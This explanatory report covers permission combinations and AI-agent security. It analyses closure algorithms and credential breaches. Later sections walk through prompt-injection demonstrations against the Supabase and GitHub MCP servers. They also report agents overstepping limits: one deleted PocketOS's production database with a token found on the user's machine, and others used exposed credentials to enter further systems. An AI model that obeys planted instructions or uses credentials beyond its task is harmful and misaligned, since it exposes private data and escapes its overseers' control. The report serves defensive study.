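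The report gives no number of victims, but Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The intruders may have exported data from fewer than that. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that several security companies, including Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium, acknowledged access to their Salesforce data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the intruders obtained business contact details and the plain text of support cases from Zscaler.

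Cloudflare published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruders spent several days learning how its Salesforce system was organised, then exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They had first checked the limits on automated requests, which Cloudflare believes they did to avoid detection. They deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the events from other logs. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, the keys that customers' programs use to control its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Cloudflare did not say how many cases the intruders took, so its count does not give a rate per case.

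Although the attack began with a stolen credential, a combination of legitimate permissions made a chatbot's token worth stealing. Each company had allowed Drift to read its Salesforce data, including support cases where staff and customers were allowed to write. A Drift token therefore gave access to any credentials they had pasted there. It is less clear how often the intruders then used those credentials. Three days before the intruders entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, Cloudflare recorded an attempt to check whether a customer's Cloudflare token worked. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare could not tell where the intruders had got it.

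Drift's email integration shows how a narrower grant can limit the damage. The intruders also stole tokens for this integration, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in what Google's researchers called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruders could not read mail in the company's other accounts.

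### Whether scanning and rotation are enough

A security team can make bulk access safer by scanning business data for secrets and *rotating* any it finds, which means replacing each credential so that the old one stops working. Once Cloudflare had rotated the 104 tokens, the intruders' copies were useless. A company that does this before a theft leaves fewer working credentials for an intruder to find.

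But scanners miss some secrets and raise many false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues tested standard patterns for secrets on their dataset and found that only 6.8% of the matches were real. Language models that also considered the surrounding text did much better on the same dataset. But on 1,489 issue reports from 178 other public repositories, their system found 26 of 30 real secrets and wrongly flagged 25 harmless strings. *RiskHarvester* (2025) cites a survey at one company in which developers ignored alerts because of false positives and time pressure. Detectors built for source code can also miss credentials written into ordinary instructions, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026).

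Security teams can reduce false alarms by acting only on credentials that a scanner can automatically confirm are working. GitGuardian says this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because many services offer no automatic way to test a credential. That figure depends on GitGuardian's own definition of "critical", and the company sells a product that ranks secrets by other signs of risk.

Companies often take longer to replace an exposed credential than to detect it. GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked in public code and still worked in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says a credential may be in build systems, several repositories and other teams' settings, so replacing it can break programs that nobody remembers depend on it, and many teams choose to do nothing. A company may also be unable to replace the credentials it finds in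 its tickets, because they often belong to customers or other suppliers. Cloudflare could replace its own tokens, but it had to urge customers to change any other passwords and keys they had shared.

Cloudflare also learned of the theft late, on 23 August, six days after the export. Salesloft's first public notice, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A customer who read only that notice had no clear reason to search its support cases for exposed secrets. Cloudflare has since begun to rotate secrets weekly for the services connected to its Salesforce system. This shortens how long a stolen token works, but a week is still ample time for an export that takes a few minutes.

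Scanning also leaves the bulk-access right in place, and it misses any secrets people paste into tickets after the last scan. It adds another bulk-access right, since the scanner has to read every ticket and message. Its results list credentials, many of them still working, and the location of each one. The company therefore has to protect the scanner's account and results as carefully as a backup of the whole system.

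## Can one tell in advance whether a set of permissions is safe?

A reviewer can compute whether a set of permissions leads to a forbidden outcome, usually in a fraction of a second. The computation needs lists of the permissions, the forbidden outcomes, and the *combination rules*, which specify what further right someone gains by holding certain rights together.

### Combination rules and closure

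Suppose a company's support desk uses an AI agent with five permissions. The agent can read tickets that outsiders write (t), read all files through the backup system (b), post replies to people outside the company (m), run jobs on the company's servers (r) and read the product documentation (d). The company wants to be sure that the agent cannot gain control of the production systems, and that no outsider can direct it to disclose internal files. Three combination rules apply:

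- The backup rule: b gives c, the credentials stored in the files.
- The production rule: c and r together give p, control of production, because a job can use the credentials to sign in from inside the network.
- The disclosure rule: t, b and m together give x, disclosure directed by an outsider. A ticket may contain a prompt injection, the backup permission supplies the files, and a reply carries them out.

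These rules describe what could happen. The agent may ignore a malicious ticket, but a reviewer who wants to rule out disclosure has to assume that it might not.

The *closure* of a set of permissions is everything a principal can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) defines the closure of a set A as the smallest set that contains A and the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in the set. A set of permissions is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome.

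A program can compute the closure as follows:

1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of inputs.
2. Put the granted permissions on a list of items to process.
3. Take an item off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that has it as an input.
4. If a counter reaches zero, add that rule's outputs to the list, except any that have been on it before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

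The table shows the counters for the support agent.

| Item processed | Backup rule (b → c) | Production rule (c, r → p) | Disclosure rule (t, b, m → x) | New item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| t | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 | c |
| m | 0 | 2 | 0 | x |
| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | p |

Processing x and p changes nothing, so the program stops. The closure contains both forbidden outcomes, and the agent's permissions are unsafe.

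Each item goes on the list at most once, and the program subtracts at most once for each input of each rule. With *n* items, *m* rules and at most *k* inputs per rule, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For an organisation with 10,000 permissions and 50,000 rules of up to five inputs, the program would need about 260,000 steps, which an ordinary computer completes in well under a second.

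### Why two safe sets can have an unsafe union

An administrator cannot check each role or agent separately and then safely combine those that pass, because the union of two safe sets of permissions can be unsafe. Spera proves this with three elements. Let u₁ and u₂ be permissions and f a forbidden outcome, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The closure of {u₁} is just {u₁}, because the rule also requires u₂, so {u₁} is safe. Likewise, {u₂} is safe. But the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, so their union is unsafe.

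The two replication rights in Active Directory are a real example, since neither exposes password hashes alone but the two together do. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and describes the proof as the first formal one for systems built from AI capabilities.

A common way to analyse access is to draw a graph, with an arrow from one permission to another if the first is enough to obtain the second. In such a graph, every path starts at a single permission. Anything a principal can reach from a combined set is therefore also reachable from one of the original sets, and two safe sets always appear to have a safe union. (Spera states this only for sets whose closures do not overlap, but it holds for all sets.)

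There is no good way to draw the three-element example as a graph. An arrow from u₁ to f would raise a false alarm about everyone who holds u₁, while leaving out the arrows would miss the danger. One could add a node for "u₁ and u₂ together", as Spera notes, but the analysis would then have to treat that node as reached only when both permissions are present, which makes the graph a list of combination rules in another form.

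The same problem arises when a company divides a job between two agents. According to *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses Spera's framework, a rule with *k* inputs that leads to a forbidden outcome creates at least 2^(*k*−1) − 1 pairs of safe sets with an unsafe union. This holds if no smaller group of the inputs is already unsafe. The disclosure rule has three inputs, so there are three ways to split them between two agents: {t, b} and {m}, {t, m} and {b}, or {b, m} and {t}. Each agent passes its own check, but together they can cause the disclosure if they can pass information to each other. A rule with ten inputs allows 511 such splits.

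Dependencies with several inputs seem common in agents' ordinary work. Spera analysed 900 recorded task sequences from two public collections and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure needs caution because an automated rule identified the dependencies in one collection, and two people checked only a tenth of the sequences. It is also unclear where the data came from, since Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), attributes the same percentage to sessions in a telecoms deployment. Even if the figure is right, it describes how tools depend on each other in harmless tasks such as booking a trip, not how often permissions combine dangerously.

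### Minimal unsafe sets and the limits of checking pairs

Adding a permission never shrinks the closure, because every rule that applied before still applies. An unsafe set therefore stays unsafe when it gains permissions, so we can describe all the unsafe sets by listing only the minimal ones. A *minimal unsafe set* reaches a forbidden outcome, but would not if any one of its permissions were removed. A set of permissions is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set.

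The support agent needs both c and r to gain control of production, p. The company does not grant c directly, and the agent can get it only through b, so any set of permissions that leads to p must contain b and r. Neither is enough alone, so {b, r} is a minimal unsafe set. Disclosure requires t, b and m. If any one of these is missing, the disclosure rule does not apply, and the other two cannot lead to p without r, so {t, b, m} is also a minimal unsafe set. These are the only two, and neither contains d. Of the 32 possible sets of the agent's five permissions, ten are unsafe, and each of the ten contains {b, r} or {t, b, m}.

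Spera's definition covers sets of any items, including ones that nobody can grant directly, so it also counts {p}, {x} and {c, r}. The first two are trivial, but {c, r} matters when a principal's permissions have changed. Suppose the company takes b away from the agent, leaving t, m, r and d. Those four permissions are safe by themselves, but if the agent copied credentials while it had b, it holds both c and r. A reviewer therefore has to compute the closure of the current permissions plus anything the principal may have kept.

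A company that checks only pairs of permissions will miss {t, b, m}. The agent's five permissions form ten pairs, of which only {b, r} is unsafe. Suppose the company finds that pair and removes r. The remaining permissions, t, b, m and d, form six pairs, all of them safe, so the agent passes the check even though it can still disclose internal files on an outsider's instructions.

Three-way failures also occur in practice. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports unsafe behaviour when three components of the software around a language model were active together, although each component was safe alone and in every pair. These were components rather than permissions, so the finding does not show how common three-way permission problems are.

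Some proposed checks for agents still work on pairs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a policy that allows, denies or audits the use of a second tool after a first. Such a policy cannot express the disclosure rule exactly. It could deny outside replies after a backup read, but this would also block replies when the agent had read no outsider's ticket. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses dangerous combinations, but he defines collusion through pairs of agents. If three agents each supplied one part of a combination, his test would flag them only if a pair of them already met the definition.

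Checking pairs is attractive when nobody knows which components people will install together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which examines add-on skills for agents, follows the approach of an earlier Android project that analysed 13 million pairs drawn from 11,996 apps. The same apps could form about 288 billion groups of three. A reviewer who knows which permissions an account holds can instead compute a single closure of the whole set, which covers combinations of every size.

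### Errors in Spera's stronger claims

Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any coNP-complete problem quickly in every case. Such a method would prove that P equals NP, which most researchers think is false.

But the problem is easy. A program computes the closure of the set to confirm that it is unsafe, then leaves out each permission in turn and confirms that the rest are safe. It doesn't need to try smaller sets, because every subset of a safe set is safe. This takes one more closure than there are permissions, so {t, b, m} takes four. So the claim can be true only if P equals NP.

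The error comes from the problem Spera bases the proof on. A *minimal transversal* of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them, but no longer does if any of its members is removed. Spera treats recognising a minimal transversal as coNP-complete, but a program can also do this quickly, by testing the set as a whole and then with each member left out in turn. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the claim. The mistake makes the method look less practical than it is.

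In discussing how to choose which capabilities to add to a system, Spera also states that the growth of the closure is *submodular*, meaning that adding a capability never enlarges the closure more when the set is already larger. The paper's three-element example contradicts this. Adding u₁ to an empty set increases the closure by one item, and so does adding u₂. If the growth were submodular, adding both could increase it by at most two, but it increases by three because f appears as well.

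Spera uses submodularity to guarantee that a *greedy* method, which always makes the addition with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Without submodularity, the greedy method can do far worse. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together yield 100 further items but nothing alone, while two other permissions each yield one further item. If only two permissions can be added, the greedy method will choose the other two and gain two items, although u₁ and u₂ would have yielded 100.

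A third error affects what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a map of what a system can safely acquire next. The proof that this map is complete assumes that every safe addition supplies the only missing input of some rule. Documentation access (d) is a counterexample, because an agent with t and b can safely receive it even though no rule uses it as an input. The assumption also fails in the three-element example, where u₁ is a safe first addition even though the only rule is missing two inputs. A reviewer who relied on this part of the map could wrongly conclude that an agent with t and b cannot safely receive anything more.

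None of these errors affects the closure algorithm, the three-element proof or the use of minimal unsafe sets to describe what is unsafe.

### What is hard to compute

Finding one minimal unsafe set within an unsafe set is easy. A program removes the permissions one at a time and puts a permission back if the set is safe without it. If it goes through the support agent's permissions in the order t, b, m, r, d, it ends with {b, r}. If it tries removing r first, it ends with {t, b, m}.

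Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be impractical because there may be too many. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires access to 20 systems, and either of two permissions opens each system. Every way of choosing one permission per system gives a different minimal unsafe set, so 40 permissions produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets. Even a fast method would have to output all of them. Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* claims that a known method can produce the list in time that grows only polynomially with its length, but elsewhere it calls the underlying problem one of the central open problems in database theory.

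It is also hard to find the smallest unsafe set, meaning the fewest permissions that together allow a forbidden outcome. Suppose the outcome requires many different credentials and each permission exposes several of them. Finding the fewest permissions that expose them all is a classic problem called set cover, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Spera's flawed proof contains an equivalent problem, so its construction does show that finding the smallest set is hard.

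A reviewer who only has to approve or reject one account's permissions can avoid both problems by computing one closure. Choosing which permission to remove from an unsafe account is a separate task for an audit.

### Using Datalog to check permissions

Organisations can compute closures with existing software for Datalog, a language for querying databases with rules of the form "if these facts are true, so is this one". Spera proves that combination rules are equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, in which every fact refers to a particular item. Each permission becomes a fact, each combination rule becomes a Datalog rule, and the closure consists of all the facts that follow. The translation works in both directions and preserves which sets are safe and which are minimally unsafe. Some established Datalog methods can also update the closure after a change without starting again.

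The equivalence also shows that combination rules cannot describe a permission that makes a set safer, because adding an item never shrinks the closure. But adding a Windows rule that denies logon, for example, can make an unsafe account safe. A reviewer can handle this by applying the denials first and then computing the closure from the remaining permissions. This works only if nothing in the closure lets the holder remove a denial.

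### Why safety is sometimes undecidable

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can decide for every protection system whether it is safe. This is the best-known result on the subject, and it seems to contradict the fast closure method. They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A command checks whether certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying users, programs and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A system is unsafe if some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it.

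Their proof shows that such a system can imitate any computer program. Each user in the table represents a cell of the program's memory, the user's rights record what the cell contains, and creating users provides more memory when needed. The system leaks a particular right only if the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will reach that state, so none can tell in general whether a right will leak. Harrison and colleagues stressed that this does not rule out deciding safety for a particular system or a restricted class of systems.

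Closure is easier because it makes stronger assumptions. The list of permissions is fixed, so nobody can create new accounts or files during the analysis, and a principal never loses anything it has gained. If only creation is ruled out, the question that Harrison and colleagues asked becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the coNP-complete problems and probably harder. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* note that the question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, in which commands can create things but never delete them.

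A third assumption is that each combination rule refers to particular permissions. The 1976 commands are templates with blanks that can stand for any user or object, so a program computing a closure has to fill in the blanks in every possible way. With 1,000 accounts, a template with three blanks becomes a billion rules. Deciding safety remains difficult even if each command makes only one change to the table. Harrison and colleagues found that safety is decidable for such systems, and that a fast method exists for any one of them, but that the problem is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected part of the proof, which had wrongly assumed that deletions never matter in these systems.

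Safety can be decidable even when a system allows new objects to be created. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in 1976, the take-grant model, whose safety could be decided in time proportional to its size. A principal with the "take" right over another can copy the other's rights, and one with the "grant" right can pass its own rights to the other. Principals can also create objects, but the designer cannot write arbitrary commands, and the model's few fixed rules are too simple to imitate a computer program.

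| System | New users or objects | Loss of rights | Rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | No | No | Any rules about particular permissions | Linear time |
| Take-grant | Yes | Yes | A few fixed rules | Linear time |
| 1976 model without creation | No | Yes | Any commands | PSPACE-complete |
| 1976 model without deletion | Yes | No | Any commands | Undecidable |
| Full 1976 model | Yes | Yes | Any commands | Undecidable |

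Organisations constantly create accounts and files, so a closure describes only one moment. Recomputing it after each change takes little computation. But if an agent can itself create accounts and give them rights, the next check may come too late. The reviewer should instead add a rule that treats the agent as already having every right it could give to a new account.

### Why separation of duty is harder to check

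Separation of duty concerns groups of people as well as single accounts. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* gives the example of a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice, confirming delivery and authorising payment. A company that requires at least three people to complete all four steps has to make sure that no two people together hold all the necessary permissions.

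Li and colleagues proved that checking such a policy directly is coNP-complete. Evaluating one group is easy, but there may be far too many groups. In a company of 1,000 people, the common policy that no single person can complete a task is easy to check, because it means checking only 1,000 individuals. A policy that requires three people means checking 499,500 pairs, and one that requires six means checking about eight trillion groups of five.

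Many systems instead use rules about roles, such as a rule that nobody may be both a buyer and a payment approver. Li and colleagues showed that a program can quickly check whether everyone's roles comply. But checking whether the role rules enforce the policy is again coNP-complete, since it depends on which permissions each role has. If one role includes every permission for the purchase, no rule about combining roles will help. Compliance with role rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a set of permissions is safe.

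Safety is also hard to decide in newer access-control systems. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that in one model, called next-generation access control, deciding safety is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Under some further realistic assumptions, their algorithm was much faster than trying every possibility, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes brought it close to its worst case.

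### How complete the rules have to be

A closure can find only the dangers that follow from its rules. Suppose the reviewer of the support agent had not known that the backups contained credentials and had left out the backup rule. An agent with b, r and d would then have passed the check, even though it could take control of production. This is an easy omission to make, because credentials often end up where nobody expects them. *When Safe Skills Collide* acknowledges a similar limit in its method, which recognises only the kinds of capability in its catalogue and sometimes misidentifies what a skill can do.

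Rules about AI agents are especially uncertain because they depend on how a model behaves. In the same paper's tests, Anthropic's Haiku model issued a whole chain of risky actions, Sonnet refused, and Opus 4.7 carried out only the download. A company that used Sonnet might leave out the rule for that chain, and its check would be wrong if someone switched the agent to Haiku.

It is easier to verify that a set of permissions is unsafe than that it is safe. If the closure contains a forbidden outcome, the program can list the rules that led to it, and an engineer can test whether each rule is true of the real system. If the closure contains no forbidden outcome, there is no such list to test, and the result shows only that the known rules don't lead to one.

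## What changes when an AI agent holds the permissions?

A set of permissions has the same closure whether a backup program, a technician or an AI agent holds it. A backup program uses only the small part of the closure its programmers intended. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may use any part. It differs from an ordinary program in five ways that affect how permissions combine.

### Many tools' permissions gather in one principal

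A company's mail system, code repository and customer database often have separate accounts, and moving information between them takes a person or a purpose-built connection. An agent that can use all three has the permissions of all those accounts at once.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, makes this easy to set up. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools, and that hundreds of MCP servers were available by early 2026. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database, to any compatible agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Each supplier can check its own server, but two servers that are safe separately can be unsafe together,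 and the supplier doesn't know what else a customer has connected to the same agent.

Even one server can bring more permissions than a task needs. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, runs an MCP server that originally offered its tools only in groups. A user who wanted one tool for reading files and another for reading pull requests (proposed changes to code) had to load 27 tools. In December 2025, GitHub let users choose individual tools, mainly to leave more room in the model's context (GitHub, 2025). Loading fewer tools also gives the agent fewer permissions to combine, but it doesn't reduce the permissions of the token behind the server, and an agent that found the token elsewhere could use all of them.

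### The agent finds sequences nobody planned

When a script publishes a website, its author has already chosen which functions it calls and in what order, and a reviewer can read it before it runs. An agent has no script to review beforehand. Shen and colleagues explain that the model decides which tools to call by interpreting their written descriptions, and that it may plan over many turns.

A small obstacle can lead an agent to use its permissions in unexpected ways. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file and instead read all the computer's environment variables, exposing live passwords. Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to programs, and they often include keys. The story comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and doesn't name the company involved,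 so it is an illustration rather than good evidence. It is plausible, though, because even an agent with no preference for powerful tools may treat an error as a problem to solve and try whatever its permissions allow.

### Text the agent reads can direct it

A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence. Willison says models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Their behaviour also varies from one run to the next, so an agent that ignores a malicious email in a test may follow it later. MCP does not solve this because, according to Shen and colleagues, it does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. They add that the model also reads tool descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence what the agent does with its other tools.

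Companies let anyone file a support ticket because a ticket is only text for an employee to read. If an agent reads the ticket, the person who filed it may be able to use the agent's permissions, so a reviewer should no longer assume that permission to file tickets is harmless. A list of the people who can direct an agent has to include everyone who can write something the agent reads.

### The agent acts under someone else's identity

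Agents often sign in as the user who started them. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that GitHub's server gives an agent access to private information because it works on the user's account. The agent has this access even if the user asked only for a summary of public bug reports, because GitHub checks the user's permissions and doesn't consider the request. If the agent misuses the access, the logs may show only the user's name.

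Other agents use a service account shared by a whole department. The account needs permission for everything any of its users might ask about, so an employee could ask the agent for a file she cannot open herself. The agent would be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

### Credentials are within the agent's reach

Coding agents commonly run on a developer's computer. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* points out that add-on skills there can reach environment variables, configuration files and the network without separate approval for each credential. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*, meaning that a program can use any permission available where it runs, without being given that permission specifically. Hardy's capabilities, which work like tickets for individual files, were meant to avoid this.

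Developers keep credentials in these places because their programs need them. An ordinary text editor could read the same files, but it isn't designed to find keys or use them. An agent might open the files while troubleshooting, recognise a key and use it. A reviewer therefore has to count the permissions of every credential the agent can read, as well as those the company granted it. Permission to read all the files on one laptop is itself a modest bulk-access right.

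### The lethal trifecta as a combination rule

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that could lead the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. The disclosure rule for the support agent, which combined tickets, backups and replies, was an instance of this combination rule.

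The trifecta is about properties rather than particular permissions, so a reviewer first has to decide which properties each permission supplies. The table does this for a hypothetical coding agent and assumes that only trusted colleagues can write in the private repositories.

| Permission | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
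| Send email | No | No | Yes |
| Read private repositories | Yes | No | No |
| Read issues in a public repository | No | Yes | No |
| Open pull requests in a public repository | No | No | Yes |
| Fetch any web page | No | Yes | Yes |

An AI agent that can fetch web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain data that the site's owner can read.

These six permissions have six minimal unsafe sets. Four are pairs: the mailbox with email, the mailbox with pull requests, the mailbox with web pages, and private repositories with web pages. The other two combine private repositories and public issues with either email or pull requests. A reviewer who looked for three separate tools would miss the four pairs.

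To support his warning, Willison lists 17 products in which such attacks had worked since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, so breaking the combination is practical when one company controls the whole product. Willison argues that vendors cannot do this for users who assemble their own tools, and advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. A later proposal, the Rule of Two, turns the same idea into a design limit.

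The trifecta does not cover everything an agent can do wrong. An agent that never reads outsiders' text could still delete a database or sign in with a password it found, so a company needs other rules to prevent those outcomes.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases to people who build applications. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an outsider could use Supabase's MCP server to read private data. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest support tickets. The agent uses a database key that bypasses all row-level rules. One ticket contains instructions to copy a private table of integration tokens into the same support conversation, and the agent may follow them. The outsider can then read the tokens by opening the conversation.

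One server provided all three parts of the trifecta, since it could read the tickets, read the private table and write a reply. Because the stolen data were credentials, someone who started with permission to file a ticket could end up with tokens for other services.

This was a demonstration, and Supabase said in its reply that nobody had reported a customer suffering a leak through MCP. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) also disputes that MCP bypasses row-level rules. It says the database still enforces them, although the server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". Both descriptions are accurate, since the database was enforcing rules that exempt this key. The leak is just as serious either way, but the key needs changing rather than the database.

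Supabase agreed with the researchers' main point, that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using a second model to spot dangerous content, but these measures only reduced the risk. It now recommends connecting agents to development or anonymised data, and keeping the setting that makes a person approve each tool call. But Supabase acknowledges that many of its users build software alone, with AI tools and directly on production databases. These users may be the least likely to set up a separate database for testing.

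Supabase also has a read-only mode, which its documentation already recommended. Willison notes that this mode removes one part of the trifecta, because the agent can no longer write the data into a ticket. It works only if the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a web tool from another supplier. Supabase also planned to add access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a server that would apply a developer's existing row-level rules. The second change would address the cause most directly.

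Supabase restates the trifecta as a model that interprets instructions, can call tools by itself, and has access to private data. This leaves out exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Almost any useful business agent would fit Supabase's description, and a developer who relied on it would not see that removing either the untrusted content or the way to send data out can prevent the leak.

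### The GitHub demonstration

The security company Invariant Labs published a similar demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), about six weeks before Willison wrote about Supabase. The user in the demonstration had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report an issue in a public repository, so the researchers planted one containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request in the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

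The researchers used demonstration repositories they had prepared themselves. Shen and colleagues describe what seems to be this demonstration as a real attack, but Invariant Labs reports no victims.

In the table's terms, the agent combined private repositories, public issues and public pull requests, and the attack needed all three permissions. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything as "working as designed". Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant says many allow calls permanently and stop watching. Invariant sells tools for monitoring agents, so it benefits when people conclude that built-in protections are inadequate. It concedes that the server's code had no flaw, and says GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing the server.

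GitHub has nevertheless made changes that address parts of it. In August 2025, it began scanning what agents send to public repositories through the server and blocking any credentials it detects, unless the user chooses to proceed (GitHub, 2025). This would stop an agent from publishing a key in a recognisable format, but not from publishing other private information, such as a salary.

In December it added two protections against planted instructions, without mentioning Invariant's demonstration. The server now removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, although visible instructions can still reach the model. In public repositories, an optional "lockdown mode" also withholds issues and comments written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code, which removes most of the outsiders' text. The agent then can no longer help with bug reports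 from strangers, which are a large part of what public issues are for. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter crude for this reason.

Lockdown mode later turned out to have a fault of its own. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) reports that when several people used the same server over the web, the server ran access checks for all of them with the credentials of whoever had signed in first. This was an ordinary programming error that is easy to make in a program that acts for many people.

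### Agents that used credentials they found

In April 2026, an AI agent used a credential from outside its task to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

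Railway has confirmed the main facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume, though nobody had told it to delete a database. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the token was long-lived and covered the whole account.

According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and found the token in an unrelated file. He said he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. Such explanations may be wrong, so the reason for the deletion is less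 certain than the deletion itself.

The agent needed only two ordinary permissions, to read files on the developer's computer and to send requests over the internet. The token then allowed it to delete the data. Railway recovered the data and made deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were. It also said it would make clearer what each token allows.

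Abdelwahab says that a token with the right scope existed. But apart from one type intended for outside applications, the narrower tokens he lists are restricted by project, not by action, so a token for the production project might still have allowed the deletion. He also claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. That would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which avoided Railway's safer routes by using a token it found. A more useful feature of the server is that it leaves no tokens on the user's disk.

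In July 2026, Lacsina's *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* reported that an experimental OpenAI agent had used exposed credentials to enter further online accounts. In October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned about AI models that had exceeded their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and reached Indian organisations' live systems. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that the models accessed business records, some confidential, through permissive cloud roles and through credentials and connection settings exposed in application configurations and public code.

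None of the affected Indian organisations had noticed the access. The AI developers discovered it in internal reviews and reported it. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which responded before publication. These cases became known only because the developers looked for them and disclosed them, so they don't show how often such access happens.

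### How often agent skills expose credentials

The evidence is better on how often the software around agents exposes credentials. An agent skill packages written instructions for the model with scripts it can run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, from April 2026, examined a random tenth of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, listed on 12 February 2026.

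The researchers searched the 17,022 sampled skills for words and patterns associated with credentials, then checked whether the instructions or code handled credentials unsafely. They ran the remaining 3,156 candidates in isolated test environments stocked with fake credentials and flagged 1,427. Three reviewers then classified the flagged skills by hand.

They confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials. The exposure was careless in 437 of these and malicious in 83. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had about 5,200 such skills, and someone who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one that exposed credentials. But people do not choose skills at random, and the popular ones may be safer or more dangerous than average.

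The most common fault in the carelessly written skills was debug logging, which accounted for 1,007 of their 1,371 issues. Developers often have a program print its settings while they debug it. In an ordinary program, the output might appear only on the developer's screen. Agent frameworks pass such output to the model, so a printed key enters the model's context, and someone can retrieve it by asking the agent. A planted instruction could also make the agent reveal the key.

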